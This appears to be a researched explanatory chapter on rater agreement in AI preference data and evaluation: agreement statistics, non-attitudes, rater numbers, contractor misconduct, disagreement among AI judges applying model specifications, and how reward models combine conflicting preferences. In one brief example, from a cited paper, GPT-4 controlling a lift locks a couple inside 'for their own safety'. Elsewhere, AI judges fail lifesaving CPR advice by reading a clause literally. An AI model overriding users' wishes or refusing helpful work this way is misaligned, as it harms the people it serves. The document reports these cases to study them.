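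Kappa therefore depends on the material as well as the raters, and developers shouldn't compare kappas from batches with very different proportions of bad answers. The low value in the original batch is still a useful warning. Each rater rejects 12 answers there, of which fewer than four are really bad, so about 70% of the rejections are mistakes. This would be a serious problem for a developer training a filter on those rejections, who could miss it by looking only at the 84% figure.

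*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) collected kappa values from several public datasets, and they ranged from 0.09 to 0.94.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge every item. Large projects rarely work that way, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of raters and copes with missing judgements. It can also treat a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

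α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Values below 0 mean that the raters disagree systematically.

*BenchBench* (2026) has a striking real example. Two people checked 146 machine-written test questions for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of them, yet alpha was only 0.32. Between them they flagged five questions, but they both flagged only one of those. They therefore disagreed on four of the 146, or 2.7%. Of their 292 judgements, six were "flawed" and 286 were "not flawed", so two judgements drawn at random would differ

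2 × 6 × 286 / (292 × 291) ≈ 4.0%

of the time. Alpha is 1 − 2.7/4.0, or about 0.32. The 97.3% mostly reflects how rare the flaws were.

Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as a minimum for reliable data, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses that threshold to separate questions people agree on from those they don't. The convention is handy, but the two raters in the kappa example would score below 0.667 on one batch and above it on another without judging any better.

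### Agreement in well-known preference datasets

When raters choose between two answers in random order, each position should win about half the time. Two raters would then agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one. The last column applies that formula to the published rates, ignoring ties.

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
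| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Screened raters with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Unscreened raters with one another | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic (2022) | Raters with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

All of these kappas fall below 0.667. Even OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions for the summaries, agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so poor raters probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

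Agreement rates also depend on how different the answers are. If two answers are so close that each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better one, two raters will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). As models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, agreement can fall without the raters getting worse.

Outsiders often can't calculate agreement between raters. According to *Whose Gold?*, each conversation in the PRISM dataset has only one rater, while the HelpSteer2 dataset contains combined scores without the raters' identities. MultiPref keeps individual verdicts from two crowdworkers and two experts on each comparison. The crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other in only 27.6% of comparisons. Developers who publish preference data should keep each verdict and an anonymous identifier for its rater.

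### Verdicts with no opinion behind them

Agreement statistics assume that every rater has an opinion to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that this assumption often fails in surveys. On several political issues, people's answers bore little relation to their own earlier answers. Many apparently had no view and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

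Ghafouri and colleagues argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that preference data contains non-attitudes too. They divide raters' responses into four types.

- A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.
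- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the reply. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if the rater is still making up their mind. This is what developers want to train on.

A single verdict isn't enough to tell which type it belongs to, so the researchers propose four consistency tests. A temporal test repeats the same item later, and unstable answers suggest non-attitudes. A framing test rewords the item without changing its meaning, which can reveal constructed preferences. An order test swaps the positions of the answers to find raters who take shortcuts, such as favouring the first answer they read. A cross-item test presents different cases that involve the same value to see whether the rater has a coherent position. All four would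 miss a rater who misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time.

### What the tests found in two datasets

The researchers applied their ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. For each person, they found pairs of items with similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

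Both figures should be read with caution. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is about 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a sensible rater should score the two differently. By the paper's breakdown, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" gaps were in the direction the researchers expected.

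The other three pairs are a better test, because the two prompts in each ask for the same thing in different words. On these, 16.7% of the gaps exceeded 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two versions, a shift that averaging over more raters wouldn't remove.

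The researchers looked more closely at the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
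| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63, 85 |

This is a small sample, and the researchers sorted it by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable opinion about the content. They couldn't imagine one about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. The link between small talk and non-attitudes therefore largely results from how they sorted the cases. The "Hello" scores may also reflect comparisons between replies, because PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring several models' replies side by side. A plain greeting might do badly next to a better one and well next to a worse one. The 44 cases exclude everyone who answered consistently, so we can't tell from them how common non-attitudes are overall.

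### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency in PluriHarms by type of harm. They calculated how much each rater's scores varied among prompts of one type and divided this by the variation expected from grouping that rater's scores at random. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Their main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

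In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to be the sum of both counts, 28 out of 150. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters changed the result for about 11% of prompts, not 18.6%.

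The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one rater considers some questions about self-harm dangerous and others innocent, while another gives all of them 90. The first rater may look less consistent, and will also give lower scores on average. So the measure itself could create some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that statistical models can allow for inconsistency, for example by adding a separate error rate for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model, but they argue that the four types need different treatment. No error rate can recover an opinion that the rater never had. They also argue that errors won't all average out, because some lean in one direction. They doubt that inattention explains all the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and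 varies with wording and content. A small set of hidden repeats is cheap. They expect human judgement to stay important in safety training and evaluation even if developers rely on it less elsewhere.

They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets. They also haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model. It might not, because a rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and they accept that training on that preference can be reasonable. Purely random verdicts mostly mean that the developer has to buy more data. The effects of wording are more worrying, and a developer won't find them by removing raters who fail hidden repeats, because a repeat uses the same words.

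### How many raters each item needs

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings can ask one person about each of 1,000 items or ten people about each of 100. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for tests that compare two models. They built a simulator and fitted it to five datasets of human judgements on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety.

For each simulated item, the program draws a set of probabilities for how people would answer. It uses these to generate K human ratings and K answers from model A. Model B's answers come from the same probabilities with random noise added, so B is worse by design. The researchers checked whether a standard statistical test could tell A from B, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and one to 500 raters per item.

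In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. For every dataset they tested, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with no more than 1,000 ratings in total. The reliable design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

Whether to add raters or items depends on the scoring method. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will give the opposite verdict 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven will still do so 25% of the time. Extra raters are therefore an expensive way to improve majority labels, and adding items is usually better if the developer only wants to know how often a model matches the majority. More raters per item are worth paying for when the developer wants to know whether the model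 reflects the 60/40 split, which three raters can't show. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a metric that uses the full spread of answers also needed the smallest total budget.

Other studies favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that also supports this for large budgets, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons.

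Real raters have habits that carry over from item to item, and allowing for these habits raises the best number of raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that modelling each rater's behaviour across items raised this number from 40 to 100 for one metric on a chatbot safety dataset.

All of this work concerns testing models, so it applies only indirectly to collecting training data. A reward model generalises from one pair to the next, which is a reason to prefer many different pairs with one verdict each. But with only one verdict per pair, the developer can't measure agreement between raters. For 10,000 ratings, a reasonable compromise would be to use 9,000 on separate pairs and the other 1,000 to get ten verdicts on each of 100 pairs.

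### Training people to give the feedback that the formula assumes

If people's choices don't fit the formula used to interpret them, a developer can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Serena Booth, a co-author, has argued that the usual formula misdescribes people.

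The participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. People could judge a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the points in it, or by its regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that turns away from its destination to collect a coin may score more points within the clip than one that drives straight there, but it makes worse decisions. Similarly, winning a lottery is better than losing one, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way.

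Most algorithms assume that people add up the points. The researchers tried several ways to move people towards one standard or the other and compared each with a control group.

| Method | People per group | Did choices move towards partial return? | Did choices move towards regret? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the calculated figure for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both |
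| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes | Better for regret, worse for partial return |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No | Yes, for both |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change | Yes, for both |

Showing people the figure is impractical outside an experiment because it requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Changing the question is much easier. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a variant with an element of chance, the question was meant to make people weigh the points in the clip together with the prospects at its end, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

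The evidence is mixed and comes from small groups. The paper concludes that all the training methods led to better learned rewards, but its summary of results marks one of them as worse. The researchers suspect that teaching regret failed to carry over to the new game because calculating it tired people out.

Another worry is that this approach trains people to match the formula instead of finding a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. They could separate the two in their experiments because they had told every participant how many points each event was worth. Nobody can give a chatbot's raters a list like that. If training made those raters' choices fit the formula better, the developer couldn't tell whether they were expressing their values more clearly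 or had stopped expressing values the formula leaves out.

In the experiment with two games, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. This seems a good reason to try a different formula before retraining the raters. The choice of standard makes little difference for a single chatbot answer because there is only one step to judge. The researchers expect their approach to matter more as language models take on long tasks with many decisions.

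### Working conditions and misconduct

Raters who know what to do may still lack the time or the will to do it. Varsha Bansal's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (the Guardian, September 2025) describes people who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, for reading, checking and rating about 500 words. Another had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer without being an expert. Raters who disagreed sometimes had to meet and agree on an answer, and by one account the more forceful person won. Google replied that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models.

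Meetings where raters settle their disagreements can make agreement statistics misleading, because they raise measured agreement even when the rater who gave way was right.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for having chatbots do their work. One contractor said it happens "all the time". Another admitted doing it and described needing "a little boost" in a joyless job. Mercor, which supplies some of these workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

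The usual statistics can miss this kind of cheating. A rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot may pass the hidden repeats and agree closely with others who do the same. The developer then pays for human judgement but gets the chatbot's preferences, including any preference for AI writing.

Reviewers therefore check the work itself for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast completion. Internal instructions that Cox obtained forbid them to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and tell them to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers also mustn't tell suspects what gave them away, since that would help cheaters avoid detection. The secrecy makes sense, but an honest rater with a stiff writing style will find it hard to answer an accusation without knowing what prompted it.

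A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, but weren't sure it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too. In a large pool, the effect is probably small. Suppose 95% of raters are honest and choose the better answer 84% of the time, while the other 5% choose the worse answer just as often. The better answer still wins 81% of the comparisons, and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 1.7 to 1.4.

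A single bad rater does more damage in a small pool. If one of the 20 people who supplied most of Anthropic's feedback had deliberately picked the worse answers, that person could have spoiled around 4% of it. Hidden items with known answers should expose such a rater fairly quickly, along with anyone who chooses at random, because the first will get almost none right and the second about half.

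## Finding out why raters disagree and deciding what to do

An agreement rate shows how often raters disagree but not why. One rater may have made a mistake. The instructions may allow two readings, and each rater may have correctly applied a different one. Or both raters may understand the instructions and the answers but have different values. A majority vote removes many random mistakes. But if the instructions are unclear, it makes the more common reading the rule without anyone noticing, and if values differ, it treats the smaller group as wrong.

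### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether their nine-year-old can walk to school alone, and mentions in passing that the route crosses a main road. Answer A suggests practising the route together first. Answer B recommends waiting a couple of years. The instructions tell raters to choose "the more responsible answer", and six out of ten choose A.

Some of the six may have missed the main road. Others may have read "responsible" as helping a child become independent, when the developer meant avoiding danger. People who noticed the road and agree on what "responsible" means can still disagree about how much risk a nine-year-old should take.

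| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Point out the overlooked fact, or give raters more time, and ask again | Correct the verdicts, and fix the training, time limit or interface that led to them |
| Unclear standard | Ask raters what the clause requires, then have them judge again under a version with only one reading | Rewrite the clause and record the decision |
| Different values | Ask which answer the instructions favour, then ask which one the rater would choose | Decide openly whose preferences count and how to combine them |

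It makes sense to run the tests in this order, after hidden repeats have identified raters who contradict themselves. Say the developer points out the main road and two raters switch to B. The developer then rewrites the clause so that the child's physical safety comes first, and nine raters say the instructions favour B. But when asked what they would tell a friend, four still choose A. So two of the original verdicts were mistakes, three more depended on the wording, and four raters disagree with the developer's policy.

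Without the last question, the developer would have seen nine raters out of ten agree and might have assumed that they shared its view. The new wording changed how they applied the instructions, but four of them still thought A was better advice.

Raters may also switch because they take a reminder as a hint. To check, the developer can remind some raters of a fact that favours A, or of one that doesn't matter, and see how many switch anyway.

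### Measuring how much the instructions leave open

Judges have discretion when the law doesn't settle a case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to raters in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They define discretion as the latitude a rater has to decide which output is better. To measure it, they take a list of principles and ask which of two answers follows each principle better, allowing "neither" as a response. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three groups.

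- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The principles have already decided, so the rater has no discretion.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other. The rater has to decide which principle matters more.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, so whatever decides the rater's choice isn't on the list.

Raters who are given two principles but no ranking have to decide for themselves which matters more. For example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful than "See a doctor", but "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts.

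Buyl and colleagues applied the method to two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. They took 21 principles from a public consultation, because neither dataset came with a full list, and had GPT-4o judge each pair by each principle. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were in conflict, and the rest were in consensus or indifference.

In Anthropic's data, the human raters went against the consensus of the principles in 28.9% of the cases where there was one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where raters gave an overall verdict, they did so in 14.4%. Buyl and colleagues call these verdicts arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and a "consensus" can be one principle favoring a response while the other 20 favor neither. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When the researchers used different language models as raters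 on Anthropic's data, GPT-4o went against the consensus it had found itself in under 1% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The figure for the human raters would presumably also change if a different model judged the principles.

Raters' choices in these conflicts show which principles they put first. The researchers counted how often each principle was on the winning side and fitted scores to the counts with the Bradley-Terry formula. No principle won every time, but in Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which is unsurprising for comparisons about harm.

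Models didn't always learn these priorities. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings of principles by the share of pairs that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, and a random ranking would average 50%. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data differed from the human raters on 14% and 21% of pairs. Two language models trained against those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before that training. But the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to judge answers, and training may have changed what the models write more than how they judge.

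A developer can use the same method with its own principles, provided raters have received them and a person checks a sample of the judgements about each principle. It can apply the error test to verdicts that go against a consensus. If the same two principles often conflict, it needs a rule for which takes priority. If indifference is common, either the answers are equally good or the list lacks a criterion that raters care about.

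No list of principles removes discretion altogether. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs uncovered but tends to create conflicts between principles. Making the principles more specific reduces these conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

### When AI judges read the same clause differently

AI judges need discretion too, even when they have a long behaviour specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such specifications contradict themselves or leave room for interpretation. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address their company's board wants a paragraph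 saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. In extra versions of each request, the user leaned towards one of the values, which made a neutral answer harder.

Twelve leading models answered the requests. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. A large spread in the scores for a request was treated as disagreement among the models. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

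The researchers used that disagreement to find faults in OpenAI's Model Spec by checking the answers of five OpenAI models against it. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests they had answered alike, and on 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or a poisoner, a model may break one of these clauses whether it helps or refuses.

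Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the check. Each read the whole Model Spec before deciding whether a response complied. Over 5,000 responses, Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42, because judges who flagged responses at random as often as these did would have agreed 52% of the time. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

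Some judges may be stricter than others, but strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. If Claude had been applying the same standard more strictly, it would have flagged everything o3 did, and the two would have disagreed only on the extra 12.6% that Claude flagged. They disagreed on 32.5% of the responses, with Claude alone flagging about 22.5% and o3 alone about 10%.

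Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Someone has to decide whether the clause on factual accuracy covers omissions.

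In another case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and received a simplified example. Claude passed the response because it was clearly educational. This time o3 was stricter and failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

Agreement doesn't prove that a clause is clear or sensible. When one user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and others offered no alternatives. All of them passed because the Model Spec didn't specify which kind of refusal was better.

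*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found cases where judges followed a clause's wording at the expense of its purpose. OpenAI's clause on preventing imminent harm tells the assistant to disclaim expertise and stick to generic advice. In one test, the judges gave failing grades to answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR might prevent the harm. A developer looking only at agreement would have missed the problem, but a doctor reading a few of those answers would probably have spotted it at once.

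### Correcting for a strict judge

When one judge really is stricter than another, its scores can still be useful for comparing models. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, tested models against rules taken from published policies, with a Claude judge scoring compliance from 0 to 1. Judges from Google and OpenAI then scored many of the same stored answers. On average, Google's judge scored 0.037 higher than the Claude judge, and OpenAI's scored 0.098 lower. One model's score varied by as much as 0.216 depending on the judge, but the order of the models hardly changed.

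Rhodes and Singer therefore advise trusting the ranking and reporting any absolute score with its range across judges. GPT-4o violated 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5% of the tested hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, depending on the judge. All three rates are high, but a buyer with a 30% limit would accept the model based on one judge's scores and reject it based on either of the others.

This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found, because a model's overall score averages over many rules, so disagreements about individual answers largely cancel out. Still, the judges in *BMMS* agreed on 84% of individual verdicts for the Claude models but only 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rhodes and Singer think weaker models give more borderline answers. As with the crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, a stable ranking of models offers little reassurance to a developer who trains on the individual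 verdicts.

A fixed correction for each company's judge wouldn't work either. A Claude model was the strictest of Zhang and colleagues' three judges, but an OpenAI model was the strictest in *BMMS*, which used different model versions and a somewhat different task. A developer who wants to correct for strictness has to measure it again whenever the judge or the task changes.

### Rules of interpretation, precedents and amendments

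Courts have long had to apply vague texts to unforeseen cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers have adopted law-like principles without the institutions that keep judges consistent. In its example, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple who didn't know about a virus lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety.

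Some legal remedies deal with how people read a rule. Lawyers distinguish textualism, which means reading a rule by the ordinary meaning of its words, from purposivism, which means reading it by its purpose. Under the Model Spec's CPR clause, a textualist judge fails the lifesaving answer and a purposivist judge passes it. Specification writers can state which approach to use.

He and colleagues tested whether this makes AI judges more consistent. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and had five language models decide whether responses from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in more than 85%.

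They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested 12 interpretive strategies on them, telling every judge to follow the same strategy each time. Two of the strategies were versions of textualism and purposivism, and the other ten came from narrower legal conventions. Almost every strategy reduced disagreement compared with giving no guidance, but none worked best for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Developers should therefore test a strategy on each rule before adopting it.

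A second legal tool is precedent. When a court settles what a clause means, later courts follow its decision in similar cases. Raters would have a searchable record of disputed answers, each with the verdict, the clause and the reason. Without the reason, nobody can tell which later cases are similar. For the homeschooling case, the record might say that a curriculum can leave out a topic at a parent's request but has to mention that colleges will expect it. A rater could apply that to a history course. Precedents can also entrench a bad decision, so someone needs the authority to overrule them. He and colleagues describe precedent but didn't test it.

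Legal systems also rank their rules; a constitution, for example, overrides a statute. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague to follow, and a developer could likewise remove a principle that is too vague to apply. He and colleagues give choosing the "most acceptable" response as an example of a hopelessly vague principle.

The remaining remedy is to amend the clause. He et al. automated this. They simulated 12 interpreters by giving one judge model each of the 12 strategies in turn, then collected conversations on which the interpreters disagreed. They showed another model a few of those conversations and had it propose ten revisions of the clause. The revision that caused the least disagreement went into the next round. In another version, they trained the revising model with a reward for making the interpreters agree and for changing few characters.

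Disagreement among the 12 interpreters was measured by entropy, which is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split six to six. On 5,000 new conversations, small changes of wording had a large effect.

| Original rule: "Your response must…" | Revision: "Your response must…" | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
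| respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

(The table shortens the rules.) An 11–1 split has an entropy of 0.414. The disagreement about threats to humanity was therefore about as large as if one interpreter in 12 had dissented in every conversation. After the revision, it was about as large as if one in 12 had dissented in 8% of the conversations.

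The rule on torture suggests why the revisions worked. Under the original wording, a response had to "discourage and oppose" torture, but most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A literal reader would say that a cake recipe doesn't meet this requirement, while a sensible one would say that the rule doesn't apply. Under the revised rule, both would pass the recipe.

But the revision also drops the duty to oppose. If a user argues that torture is justified, a reply that neutrally lists the arguments on each side could satisfy the new rule and break the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the final wordings saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues treat opposing and merely not condoning as different. (Their discussion accidentally swaps the original and the revision.) They also warn that agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still means what its writer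 intended. Whoever wrote the clause should approve any change, ideally after seeing a few cases in which the verdict would change.

Laws usually come with a record of the reasons behind them, but lists of principles for AI rarely do, as He et al. point out. If OpenAI had recorded why it wanted only generic advice in emergencies, raters could tell whether the reason applies to CPR.

### What a reward model does with different values

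None of these methods helps when raters agree about what the instructions say but still want different answers. Ordinary preference-based training doesn't detect this kind of disagreement. It pools the verdicts and fits one score to each output, which combines the raters' conflicting preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters judge by different criteria and the data don't record which rater used which criterion, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and the last gets no points, the next gets one, and so on. If every pair of outputs is compared equally often, this gives the same ranking as the average share of comparisons that each output wins.

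Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row below shows how often that answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Borda count ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, lists this as a familiar defect of the method, which can fail to choose an option that would win a majority vote against each of the others.

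Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these verdicts puts B about 0.3 above A, and C about 1.5 below B. The model predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. More data won't fix this, because no set of single scores can fit all three rates. If everyone prefers B to C, C's score has to be far below B's, and if A is slightly above B, nearly everyone should prefer A to C as well, but only 60% do. A developer can look for this kind of misfit by having many people judge the same few groups of answers and comparing the model's predictions with the real rates.

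Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Including C changed the winner even though nobody ranked it first. A normal election at least has a fixed, public list of candidates, but a language model can write endless answers to the same prompt, and the answers that raters see change as it trains. The developer's choice of which answers to sample therefore affects the result even if no rater changes their mind.

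B is still a reasonable choice because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Whether a compromise should beat the majority's favourite is a question about fairness, but the training formula determines which one wins without anyone having considered that question.

Borda count also underweights people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it with averaging how much each answer is worth to each person. Borda count in effect replaces that worth with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the alternatives. An answer that changes one person's life and one that is merely another person's favourite both end up near the 100th percentile.

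Their example is information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Suppose this information makes an answer 10 points better for the quarter of students who qualify, and 1 point worse for everyone else because the answer is longer. The average student gains 1.75 points (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1). But in direct comparisons, the answer without the information wins 75% of the time, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

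### Disagreements that don't need a winner

Some raters who choose different answers would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that forced comparisons hide this. For example, one Malaysian might say their country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another might say 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. A forced comparison records one of these answers as worse, even if both raters would accept either.

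Chua and colleagues gave 20 Malaysian participants questions based on local online discussions, each with three answers written by language models. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and explained why. Three people judged each of the 107 questions. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The researchers conclude that picking a single winner discards widely supported answers.

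The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, most of an answer's three raters would have accepted it 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would have had majority acceptance on about 80% of questions. The result therefore shows that these participants found most answers acceptable, but not that the accepted answers express distinct cultural viewpoints. The written explanations are better evidence for that, but the paper quotes only a few.

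The method is still useful because letting raters mark both answers as acceptable allows the developer to separate mild preferences from real objections. In the example with A, B and C, the 40% who rank A last might find it acceptable or deeply offensive, and their comparisons would be the same either way.

AI judges also need options such as "equal" and "depends". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models these options when asking which of two values mattered more. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. If the models had been forced to choose, all of those answers would have looked like preferences.

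### Choosing how to combine preferences

If raters object to each other's choices, someone has to decide how to combine those choices, and every method gives some people more say than others.

| Method | What it chooses from A, B and C | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | The larger group, however small its lead |
| Ordinary reward model | B | Everyone who rated, in proportion to how many verdicts they gave |
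| Reward model that predicts a distribution | A or B, depending on how the developer reads the distribution | Everyone who rated, weighted by a rule that the developer sets |
| Separate models by group | A for one group, B for the other | The user's own group, as the developer defines it |
| Public input on the standard | Whatever the agreed standard favours | The people consulted, and whoever edits their proposals |

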